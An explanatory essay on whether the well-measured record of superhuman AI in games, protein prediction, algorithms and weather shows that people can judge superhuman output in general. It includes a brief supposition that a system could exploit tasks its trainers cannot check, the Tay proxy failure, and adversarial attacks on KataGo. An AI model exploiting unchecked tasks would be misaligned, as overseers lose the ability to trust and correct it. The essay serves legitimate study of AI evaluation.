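# Selection effects in the record of superhuman AI systems that were measured well

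## The record of superhuman systems and the claim drawn from it

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does better than the best human experts, or than the best earlier methods, by a stated measure. Such systems have appeared since the 1990s, and the best known play games, predict protein structures, discover algorithms, or forecast the weather. In each field, people could establish with little room for argument that the machine had done better. Some researchers conclude that people will continue to be able to judge AI systems that surpass them. Others suspect a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way cases enter a sample depends on the property being studied. In their view, researchers chose these problems because they could score the results, so clear scores are to be expected.

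The phrase "by a stated measure" is needed because people use "superhuman" loosely. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) lists several possible meanings: better than the average person, the average expert, any human, or the whole of humanity working together. In Go, the natural comparison is with a champion. Weather forecasts aren't calculated by hand, so a weather system has to beat the best existing software.

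### The four fields

The record of superhuman systems begins with games. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. Computers could not match the best players at Go, a board game with vastly more possible positions than chess, until DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo. In *AlphaGo* (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reported that the program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nothing. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one (Fast Company Middle East, 2026). A successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that within 24 hours AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and that it beat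 a world-champion program in each.

Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, describes the match with Lee as the signal that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. Predicting protein structure became the most famous of these. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for half a century to predict the shape from the chain. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a blind trial, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered the 2020 round and finished far ahead of the 145 other entries counted in *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to assess that round, found in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that many of AlphaFold 2's models were nearly indistinguishable from structures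 measured in laboratories.

A new algorithm has to beat the best one that anyone has written down. In 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaDev system found sorting algorithms that were faster than routines programmers had tuned by hand. A later system, AlphaEvolve, discovered new ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers on which much of scientific computing depends, according to daily.dev's summary of Hassabis's anniversary essay.

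In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of weather data, forecast the weather up to ten days ahead more accurately on most measures than the leading conventional model, a physics simulation run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) groups weather forecasting with protein prediction as fields where comparable methods now learn from large datasets.

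### Truth, judges and stand-ins

These results were beyond dispute because they were scored against ground truth, the fact used to check an answer. For a forecast of Thursday's temperature, the ground truth is the actual temperature on Thursday.

Evaluators also need a way to establish the truth even when they are less skilled than the system. This independent judge can be a rule, a proof, a computation or a later observation. For example, a beginner who knows how the pieces move can confirm that a grandmaster is in checkmate.

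Often there is no such judge. Jan Leike, who has worked on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, discusses this problem in his July 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the cases that interest him, he says, the truth exists but evaluators don't get to see it, so they build proxies, which are quantities they score in place of the thing they care about. A system can do well on a proxy and still fail at what people care about, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did. Its objective was to engage people on Twitter, and racist insults turned out to be the best way to do that, according to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Microsoft withdrew the bot in less than a day.

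Tasks differ in how easily their results can be judged. Following an earlier essay by Leike, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria on which experts agree. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they easily recognise a picture of a bus, though they can't spell out exactly what makes it one. The paper, which is mostly about research carried out by AI agents, raises concerns only about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence.

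### Evaluation is easier than generation

The optimistic claim is that people can still tell good output from bad even as AI systems become better than people at producing it. A much-quoted principle behind this claim comes from Leike, whose full argument is more hedged than the slogan.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk given that February, Leike (2023) begins by arguing that as AI advances, systems take on harder tasks, while the difficulty of the tasks that unaided people can reliably evaluate stays roughly the same. Beyond some point, he expects this to cause trouble for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model toward the answers that human raters prefer.

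Leike responds with the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. The formal version comes from computer science, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems, such as large sudokus, have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Leike also gives everyday examples. Spectators can see who is winning a match that they could never play in, and if they couldn't, there would be no professional athletes, because nobody would know who was good. Shoppers can tell which smartphone they prefer without knowing how to build one.

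Leike had made the same case in writing in December 2022, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, with two further examples. One is that a firm would promote and dismiss people more or less at random if assessing their work did not take far less effort than doing it. The other is academic peer review. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews of it take about 12 hours in all. Yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This agreement is evidence that brief checking detects something real, but weaker evidence that it detects the truth, since two committees can share a mistake. Leike himself claims only that checking is easier than doing for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS. He also names exceptions, such as handwriting, where signing your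 name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature.

The principle becomes a plan when AI systems help with the checking. Suppose a model writes more code than a person can review, and a second model points to one line and gives an input that makes the program go wrong. The person can confirm the bug, although she would probably never have found it alone. Leike imagines building up levels this way. At level one, people judge unaided. At level two, they judge with an assistant they trained only on level-one tasks, at level three with a level-two assistant, and so on.

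Leike says the weak point is knowing which level a task belongs to, and so when to trust the assistant. A system might work out that its trainers cannot check a certain task and do as it likes there. He also guesses that human institutions already work at a mixture of levels and evaluate worse at the higher ones. For example, he doubts that anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are good.

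In the talk, Leike uses chess as an example of a domain with superhuman systems. He says chess is really easy because one can just look at who won. The system may play any legal move, and developers can train it on the result without having to understand its strategy.

He does not mention proteins, algorithms or weather, but the argument can be extended to them. People can compare a predicted protein shape with a measured one, time a sorting routine, and check a forecast against the weather that follows, even if they could not have made the prediction, written the routine or produced the forecast themselves. Together, the four fields look like a track record in which machines repeatedly overtook their evaluators and the evaluators could still tell how well the machines had done. If that has been true every time so far, it seems reasonable to bet that it will be true the next time.

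Leike made that bet with reservations. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he is more optimistic than before about aligning current models, but he says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what the models produce. His team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He writes that how to judge models whose actions people no longer understand is an unsolved problem.

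### One task and all tasks

The four fields clearly show that people can score a superhuman system on a particular task. The track-record argument conflates this with the much larger claim that people can judge superhuman output in general, including on whatever task the system takes on next.

In chess, the rules determine who won, but it is much harder to determine how good a position is for White on move 20 when the player assessing it is stronger than any human. Leike concedes in a 2022 essay that evaluating a position well can be difficult. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, list valuing chess positions, forecasting future events and making legal judgments as tasks where it may be impossible to say whether an answer is correct. They argue that human opinion is a poor proxy for ground truth when a system outperforms humans, so they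 look for contradictions instead. For instance, a chess engine assigned opposing valuations to two equivalent boards. Such a contradiction proves that at least one valuation is wrong, but an engine that never contradicted itself could still be wrong throughout.

The people who scored AlphaZero did not need to follow its play, because the rules of the game gave them an independent way to determine the result, however strong the player. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* notes that Go has rules that designate a winner and an Atari game generates its own score, but that evaluation is less simple for a system that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. How far the four fields support the larger claim depends on how often such a method is available, and the four fields were far from a random sample in that respect.

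### The rival reading

On the rival reading, researchers tackled these problems because they could score them, and the clean scores reflect the choice of problems more than any general ability to evaluate. A program that learns by trial and error needs an objective function, a quantity to maximise, and games come with one. AlphaZero received plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. A self-driving car would need a carefully worded objective that somehow weighed the law and the value of human life. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," Domingos told Quanta Magazine in 2018. King makes a related observation about science, where people generally give a predictive model its problem, data and measure of success before it starts. The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* applies the idea to the benchmarks researchers now use to track AI progress. Fuzzy tasks are hard to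 grade, so they tend to be left out, and models do better where they can check their own work as they go, so the benchmarks probably overstate models' abilities. If that is right, a problem had to be easy to score to enter the record, and the record would look just as clean even if people were hopeless at judging AI work on everything else.

Both sides agree on what the systems did. They disagree about whether a record of superhuman systems that people measured well gives any reason to expect that people could tell good work from bad where no rulebook, measurement or later event will settle the matter. Examples of such work are drafting an economic policy and deciding which of two research programmes to fund.

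## How success was scored in games, protein structure, algorithms and weather

In all four fields, the scoring is arithmetic that a reader can do by hand on a small example. Establishing the ground truth was harder, and for proteins and weather it took laboratories, satellites and a fair amount of theory.

### Games

The rules of chess and Go settle the result of one game. To state how much better one player is than another, or to compare players who have never met, chess organisers use ratings named after Arpad Elo, the physicist who devised them. Elo's formula turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

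E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. If she is 400 points ahead, D/400 is 1, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so she should take about 91 points from 100 games. A gap of 200 points gives 0.76, and no gap gives 0.50. After each game, her rating moves by a fixed multiple, often 20, of the difference between her actual and expected scores. With a multiple of 20, a 400-point favourite gains less than 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat.

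The formula can also convert a score into a rating gap, since a player who scores a fraction E is ahead by 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)) points. Before AlphaGo played a professional, DeepMind entered it in a tournament against the other leading Go programs. Hassabis reported in January 2016 that it lost one game out of 500. Those odds of 499 to 1 correspond to a gap of roughly 1,080 points.

AlphaGo played far fewer games against people than against other programs. Its 4–1 win over Lee Sedol corresponds to a gap of about 240 Elo points, but that estimate is very loose, because a given player would win at least four games out of five against an equal opponent about 19% of the time (6 chances in 32). The 5–0 result against Fan Hui gives no finite estimate, because the formula goes to infinity for a perfect score, and a player would sweep an equal opponent once in 32 attempts. The two matches therefore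 left AlphaGo's margin over the best humans uncertain, though it clearly won both. More games would have narrowed the estimate, and programs can play each other thousands of times.

Early in AlphaGo's training, DeepMind used a different measure, how often the program predicted a human expert's move. After training on 30 million moves from expert games, it was right 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. But a program that scored 100% on this test would only play as well as the experts it copied. Winning games has no such limit, so DeepMind then had AlphaGo play thousands of games against itself and adjusted it by trial and error. AlphaZero later learned without any human games.

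These results also gave people a reason to trust moves they could not yet explain. *How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023) discusses research on how top chess players changed after AlphaZero's unusual style became public around the end of 2018. Most of the top ten changed little, but Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, began to push the pawn in front of his king's rook early in the game far more often, as AlphaZero did, and he gave up material more readily. He lost no classical games in 2019 and gained 37 rating points. By Elo's formula, this gain raises the expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 0.50 to 0.55. Nielsen cautions that nobody knows how much of the gain Carlsen owed to AlphaZero.

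### Protein structure

A chess result is known as soon as the game ends, but determining a protein's shape can take a laboratory months. Researchers could test their prediction methods on proteins whose shapes were already public, but readers then had to trust that the researchers had not picked flattering examples or tuned the methods to known answers. Nielsen recalls that in the 1990s a group at Johns Hopkins claimed to have largely solved protein structure prediction, decades before anyone had.

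CASP removes the need for that trust by a blind procedure:

1. The organisers find proteins whose structures laboratories are working out and expect to finish soon.
2. They release the sequence of amino acids, but no structure, because none exists yet.
3. Each team submits its predicted structure.
4. The laboratories finish their measurements, and assessors compare every prediction with the measured structure.

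Blind testing mattered especially for AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind had trained it on about 170,000 structures from the public protein database. The CASP structures were not in that database when AlphaFold 2 predicted them, so it could not have memorised them.

The assessors' main score is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score). It uses one atom from each amino acid, the alpha-carbon, which lies on the protein's backbone. Software lays the predicted chain over the measured one as closely as it can. GDT_TS is the average of four percentages, the shares of alpha-carbons that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre).

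A toy protein of ten amino acids (biologists call them residues once they are in a chain) might have errors of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 2.7, 3.6, 6.0 and 12.0 Å.

| Cutoff | Residues within it | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Å | 4 of 10 | 40 |
| 2 Å | 6 of 10 | 60 |
| 4 Å | 8 of 10 | 80 |
| 8 Å | 9 of 10 | 90 |

The four percentages add up to 270, and a quarter of that is a GDT_TS of 67.5. (The real software looks for the best overlay separately at each cutoff. The toy uses a single overlay.)

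The root mean square distance, a more familiar measure, is the square root of the average squared error. For the toy protein it is 4.6 Å, mostly because of the one residue that is 12 Å out. If that residue, at the loose end of the chain, were 30 Å out, the root mean square distance would rise to 9.8 Å, while GDT_TS would stay at 67.5. GDT_TS was therefore a better guide to how much of a protein a team had got right.

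Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University researcher whose own methods competed in the same field, explained the scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). He wrote that a random prediction scores about 20, one with the right overall fold scores about 50, and an accurate fold usually scores around 70. Scores above 90 also require the fine details to be right, including the side branches of the chain. He considered scores above 95 to be within experimental accuracy.

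Through the 2010s, the winning teams typically scored between 30 and 50 on the hardest category, proteins with few known relatives. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in that category in 2020. Its median over all targets was 92.4, and it gave the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets. AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s. When he first heard that DeepMind would call the problem solved, he assumed a median of about 80.

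He looked for ways the result might mislead, such as easy targets that year or a high median that hid some bad failures. The organisers had measured the targets' difficulty and found them harder than those of the previous few rounds. AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on only five of the 93 targets it predicted. Three of those five proteins were parts of larger complexes, which it was not built to model. Laboratories had measured the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique often used on floppy proteins with no single well-defined shape.

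Nielsen gives AlphaFold 2's typical backbone error as 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best team, while AlQuraishi's figures imply a median of about 1.6 Å. The lower figure leaves out the worst-placed 5% of residues in each protein, which the higher one includes. This can make a large difference. In the toy protein, dropping the single worst residue cuts the root mean square distance from 4.6 to 2.7 Å.

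The measured structures also contain errors. Crystallographers record how a protein's crystal scatters X-rays and work back to a shape, usually from an initial guess, and some now use AlphaFold's prediction as that guess. Nielsen cites a 2022 comparison of 904 human proteins, which concluded that AlphaFold's predictions were usually more accurate than structures found by NMR. If so, some of AlphaFold 2's poor scores on NMR targets may have come from measurement errors, since a low GDT_TS can result from either a bad prediction or a bad measurement.

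### Algorithms

For algorithms the check can be exact. Matrix multiplication is the clearest case. To multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B in the usual way takes eight multiplications of single numbers. The top-left entry of the answer, for example, is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, where a₁₂ means the number in row 1, column 2 of A, and each of the other three entries also needs two products. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The scheme, in the layout used by Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, begins with these products:

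| Product | Formula |
|---|---|
| p₁ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) |
| p₂ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ |
| p₃ | a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂) |
| p₄ | a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁) |
| p₅ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ |
| p₆ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) |
| p₇ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) |

Strassen claimed that p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ equals the top-left entry. Anyone who can expand brackets can check this:

- p₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂
- p₄ = a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁
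- −p₅ = −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂
- p₇ = a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂

In the sum, a₁₁b₂₂, a₂₂b₁₁, a₂₂b₂₂, a₂₂b₂₁ and a₁₂b₂₂ cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, the correct top-left entry. The other three entries, p₃ + p₅ (top right), p₂ + p₄ (bottom left) and p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆ (bottom right), work out in the same way. These expansions prove that the scheme is correct for every pair of 2×2 matrices, so nobody needs to test it on examples.

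The expansion never swaps the order of an a and a b, so the entries can themselves be matrices, and one can apply Strassen's scheme to blocks, then to blocks within blocks. Two rounds multiply 4×4 matrices in 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. Small reductions compound with each level. Used six levels deep on matrices with 4,096 rows, a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices in 48 multiplications would need about 12% fewer multiplications than one that takes 49.

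A computer does the expansion for larger schemes. Moran and colleagues set out the conditions a scheme must meet, known as the Brent equations. There is one equation for every way of choosing one entry from A, one from B and one from the answer. The scheme's coefficients must combine to exactly 1 if the product of the first two entries belongs in that entry of the answer, and to 0 if it does not. A 2×2 scheme must satisfy 64 equations and a 4×4 scheme 4,096, which a laptop can check quickly. Finding a scheme that satisfies them is harder. Mathematicians still don't know the smallest number of multiplications needed for 3×3 matrices, though the best known scheme uses 23.

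DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero, turned this search into a single-player game. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes the board as a three-dimensional grid of numbers representing the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts the contribution of one product and loses the player a point. When every number on the board reaches zero, the moves form a correct scheme, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications. For most matrix sizes of interest, the game has more than a trillion possible moves at each step, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. To keep the arithmetic exact, the program could choose coefficients only from a short list, such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

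AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices in 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 that Fawzi and colleagues knew of. The method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so unwanted terms such as 2a₁₁b₁₁, which would make the result wrong in ordinary arithmetic, equal zero. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor cut the count for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one from 80 to 76.

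The best known count of 49 multiplications for ordinary 4×4 matrices stood until AlphaEvolve. In this system, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic scorer runs each new version, and the better versions are used in the next round of proposals. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for multiplication schemes rather than writing the schemes directly. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) scored each search program by the fewest multiplications it reached and by how often it reached that number from random starts. They rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number before checking, because a scheme must be exactly correct. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known count for 14 sizes of matrix and found a scheme with 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers.

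Novikov and colleagues called AlphaEvolve the first method to find such a scheme. The expansion proves that the scheme is correct, but it can't prove that nobody found one earlier. Igor Kaporin had published a 48-multiplication scheme for complex numbers in November 2024, about six months before the AlphaEvolve paper. Kaporin's scheme is different from AlphaEvolve's, and Moran and colleagues proved that the standard transformations can't convert it to ordinary real numbers. So even in mathematics, showing that a result is better than the best earlier method takes a literature search as well as a calculation.

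AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying 4x4 matrices used complex numbers, which are slower to multiply on a computer. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) converted the scheme to fractions and includes a program that readers can run to check it. The converted scheme works in any number system where one can divide by 2. It needed 315 additions and other fast operations alongside the 48 multiplications. Because fewer multiplications do not automatically make a faster program, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduced the 315 to 204 in October 2026.

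AlphaEvolve has also contributed to a more theoretical record. As matrices grow, the number of operations needed to multiply them grows as some power of their size. That power is 3 for the usual method and about 2.81 for Strassen's, and nobody knows the lowest possible power. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues) lowered the best proven upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The team's new optimisation method produced about three-fifths of the gain, and AlphaEvolve's refinements of it produced the rest.

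The verification relies on a theorem from an earlier paper, published in 2025, that any set of numbers meeting a long list of constraints establishes an upper bound. Dupont and colleagues searched over about 7 million numbers, where the previous record used about 25,000, but to verify a candidate they only had to check that it met the constraints.

### Weather

The standard score for weather forecasts is root mean square error (RMSE), which is calculated in the same way as the distance measure for proteins. If a model forecasts noon temperatures of 14, 18, 9 and 21 degrees for four cities, and thermometers then show 13, 20, 9 and 18, the errors are +1, −2, 0 and +3. The squared errors are 1, 4, 0 and 9, their average is 3.5, and the square root of that is about 1.9 degrees. A forecast that missed by 1.5 degrees in every city would have the same average miss but a lower RMSE, 1.5, because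 squaring penalises large errors more heavily. Meteorologists calculate RMSE separately for each variable, height and number of days ahead, so a comparison of two models produces a scorecard.

Most of the atmosphere has no thermometer in it, so forecasters fill the gaps with an analysis, which is a best estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. An analysis combines observations with a short forecast from a physics model, so it is partly a product of theory, as a measured protein structure is. The best-known archive of these estimates is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026), for example, scored a physics model and an AI model against ERA5 on 100 forecast dates chosen at random from July to November 2025.

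RMSE suits a single forecast. But small errors in the starting conditions grow, so after a week or so forecasters want to know how likely each outcome is. They run an ensemble, many forecasts from slightly different starting points, and score it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The score is the average distance between the ensemble's members and what happened, minus half the average distance between the members. A lower score is better.

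If a three-member ensemble forecasts 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the day reaches 21, the members' errors are 3, 1 and 1, which average 1.67. The average distance between members, over all nine ordered pairs and counting each member's zero distance from itself, is 16/9, or 1.78, and half of that is 0.89. The CRPS is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78. A single forecast of 20 would score its error, 1, so the ensemble's spread improves the score. Too much spread worsens it. An ensemble of 10, 20 and 30 has the same average forecast but a CRPS of 2.56. In the long run, a forecaster gets the best CRPS by giving the probabilities she actually believes, without exaggerating or hedging.

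GraphCast produced a single forecast. Google DeepMind's GenCast, which followed in December 2024, produced ensembles and had better CRPS scores than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most measures.

Weather centres now run such models themselves. ECMWF's first one, AIFS, makes single forecasts. *MAUSAM* (2025), a test of AI weather models on the South Asian monsoon, reports that AIFS was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and then on ECMWF's more recent operational analyses. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, has 50 members plus an unperturbed control forecast, and ECMWF upgraded it to a second version in May 2026. Its developers trained it directly on a form of CRPS, adjusted to avoid penalising small ensembles for their size. AIFS ENS still takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system.

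Recent scores mostly favour the AI models, but not everywhere. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), on a newer Google model, calls ECMWF's physics ensemble the long-standing gold standard and describes the AI models' lead over it as generally quite large. For tests on the weather of 2024, the researchers used a version trained only on data up to the end of 2023, so that, as in CASP's blind tests, the model could not have seen the answers. The physics ensemble's scores varied with where the researchers had downloaded its forecasts, which slightly penalised it in some comparisons, but they judged the effect too small to change their conclusions.

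ECMWF's scorecards, as summarised in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), show the AI ensemble significantly ahead of the physics ensemble on average CRPS in the tropics and in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. It was behind in the southern hemisphere outside the tropics. In the paper's own test, on wind speed ten metres above the ground, the physics ensemble was clearly better at every forecast length before any statistical correction of the forecasts. Each result is calculated from forecasts and weather records, so none depends on anyone's judgement about weather. But which model is better depends on the place and the variable. The claim that AI has overtaken conventional forecasting means that it leads on most entries on a scorecard, which is a weaker claim than that AlphaGo beat Lee.

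### What the four kinds of scoring share

Each field had an independent standard for success. Games were scored by their rules, algorithms were checked by computation, and protein and weather predictions were compared with measurements that rely on instruments and some theory. Those measurements contain some error, which hardly matters when the lead is as large as AlphaFold 2's but matters more when weather models perform similarly.

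Scoring these systems never required a judge as skilled as the system at its task, though it sometimes required great skill of another kind. A crystallographer trains for years and may spend months on one protein, but she doesn't need to know how to predict its shape from its sequence. Her measurement would be just as useful for scoring a predictor ten times better than AlphaFold 2, up to the limit of the measurement's accuracy.

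The measures were also older than the systems, most of them by decades. People have played Go for more than 2,500 years, and the International Chess Federation adopted Elo's ratings in 1970. CASP had run for 26 years when AlphaFold 2 won it. Strassen's 49 multiplications had been the record since 1969, 53 years before AlphaTensor, and statisticians proposed CRPS in the 1970s. DeepMind therefore could not have designed any of these measures to favor its own systems, and each allowed comparison with earlier attempts.

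Existing measures also gave developers something to train on, so in several cases the measure used to show that a system was superhuman had helped to make it so. AlphaZero learned from the results of its games, and AlphaTensor from its count of multiplications. ECMWF's ensemble learned from a form of CRPS, the score forecasters then used to compare it with the physics model. AlphaEvolve could not start without an automatic score to improve.

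## What those scores left out

The scores in all four fields are exact, meaning that two people who apply the same formula to the same data will get the same number. But most scores are incomplete, because a system can do well on them and still fail at what people want from it. A spelling test has right and wrong answers, but a child can pass it and still write badly.

Algorithms come closest to having both properties, though a program that uses few multiplications isn't necessarily fast. In the other three fields, researchers found larger gaps, some of them years after the systems had beaten every rival on the usual score.

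### A weakness that Elo ratings missed

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to download. KataGo learned mostly as AlphaZero did, by playing against itself. Its strength depends on its "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

The team trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict the replies. It could run it on any position but could not see the network's weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

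The first adversary won by something close to a technicality. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The team then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

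A repeat of the attack on the repaired program exposed a flaw in how KataGo judged the board. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
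|---|---|---|---|
| None | Repaired | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Repaired | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

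The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a co-author and a novice at the game, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, an online record of the matches. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the adversary's method from its games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

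Elo ratings could not have revealed this. Over 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary won 97.3%, equivalent to a lead of about 620 points. That would put it far above any human, yet a novice beats it. No set of ratings fits all of these results, because ratings put players in a single order and these results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

A rating also summarises only the games a player has played. KataGo had played against copies of itself and against people or programs trying to play good Go, and none of them had steered it into building a ring of stones. Its rating was accurate for those games but a poor guide to how it would do against an opponent who played badly in one particular way.

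Defending against the trick proved difficult, even though a person can explain it to a beginner. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice on ring positions.** KataGo's developer had begun starting a small share of its training games from such positions in December 2022. The original adversary stopped winning, but a retrained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Another attacker won 91% against an earlier version at 512 visits with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.
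- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program could beat nearly everything it had met. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The team rebuilt the program around a vision transformer, a design that processes the board in another way. Ring attacks beat that too.

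The defences helped somewhat, since attackers won less often when KataGo searched deeply. The researchers suspect that self-play caused the weakness, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength is unlikely to explore strange positions.

### What single-chain accuracy leaves out

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS of 92.4 showed that it could place the backbone of a single protein chain very accurately, and later evidence has supported this. *AlphaFold two years on* describes a test on 215 crystal structures that laboratories had solved by harder methods, probably because no initial guess at the shape had worked. A guess generally has to lie within about 1.5 Å of the true structure to work, and AlphaFold's predictions worked as guesses for 208 of the 215. In the 2024 round of CASP, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, entrants collectively predicted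 the correct fold for all the individual protein domains.

AlphaFold attaches a confidence estimate to each part of its prediction, but some parts with high confidence are wrong. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* compares its predictions with crystallographic maps, the experimental data to which crystallographers fit their models. Many matched remarkably well. Others differed from the maps even where AlphaFold's confidence was very high, with whole domains at the wrong angle to each other or side chains out of place. The researchers recommend treating a prediction as a hypothesis and checking its details by experiment. The organisers of CASP have found that developers' own accuracy estimates are consistently reliable. These findings are compatible because estimates can be right on average and still mislead a biologist who cares about one protein.

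Proteins also do much of their work by binding to other molecules, and a single-chain score does not measure this binding. Many drugs are small molecules, or ligands, that bind in a pocket of a protein. CASP resumed systematic scoring of ligand predictions only in 2022, with 16 target proteins. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* describes a much more practical test two years later, in which 32 research groups tried to predict 233 complexes supplied by two drug companies. CASP's organisers concluded that deep-learning predictions were often less accurate than experiments, especially where there were few similar structures to learn from.

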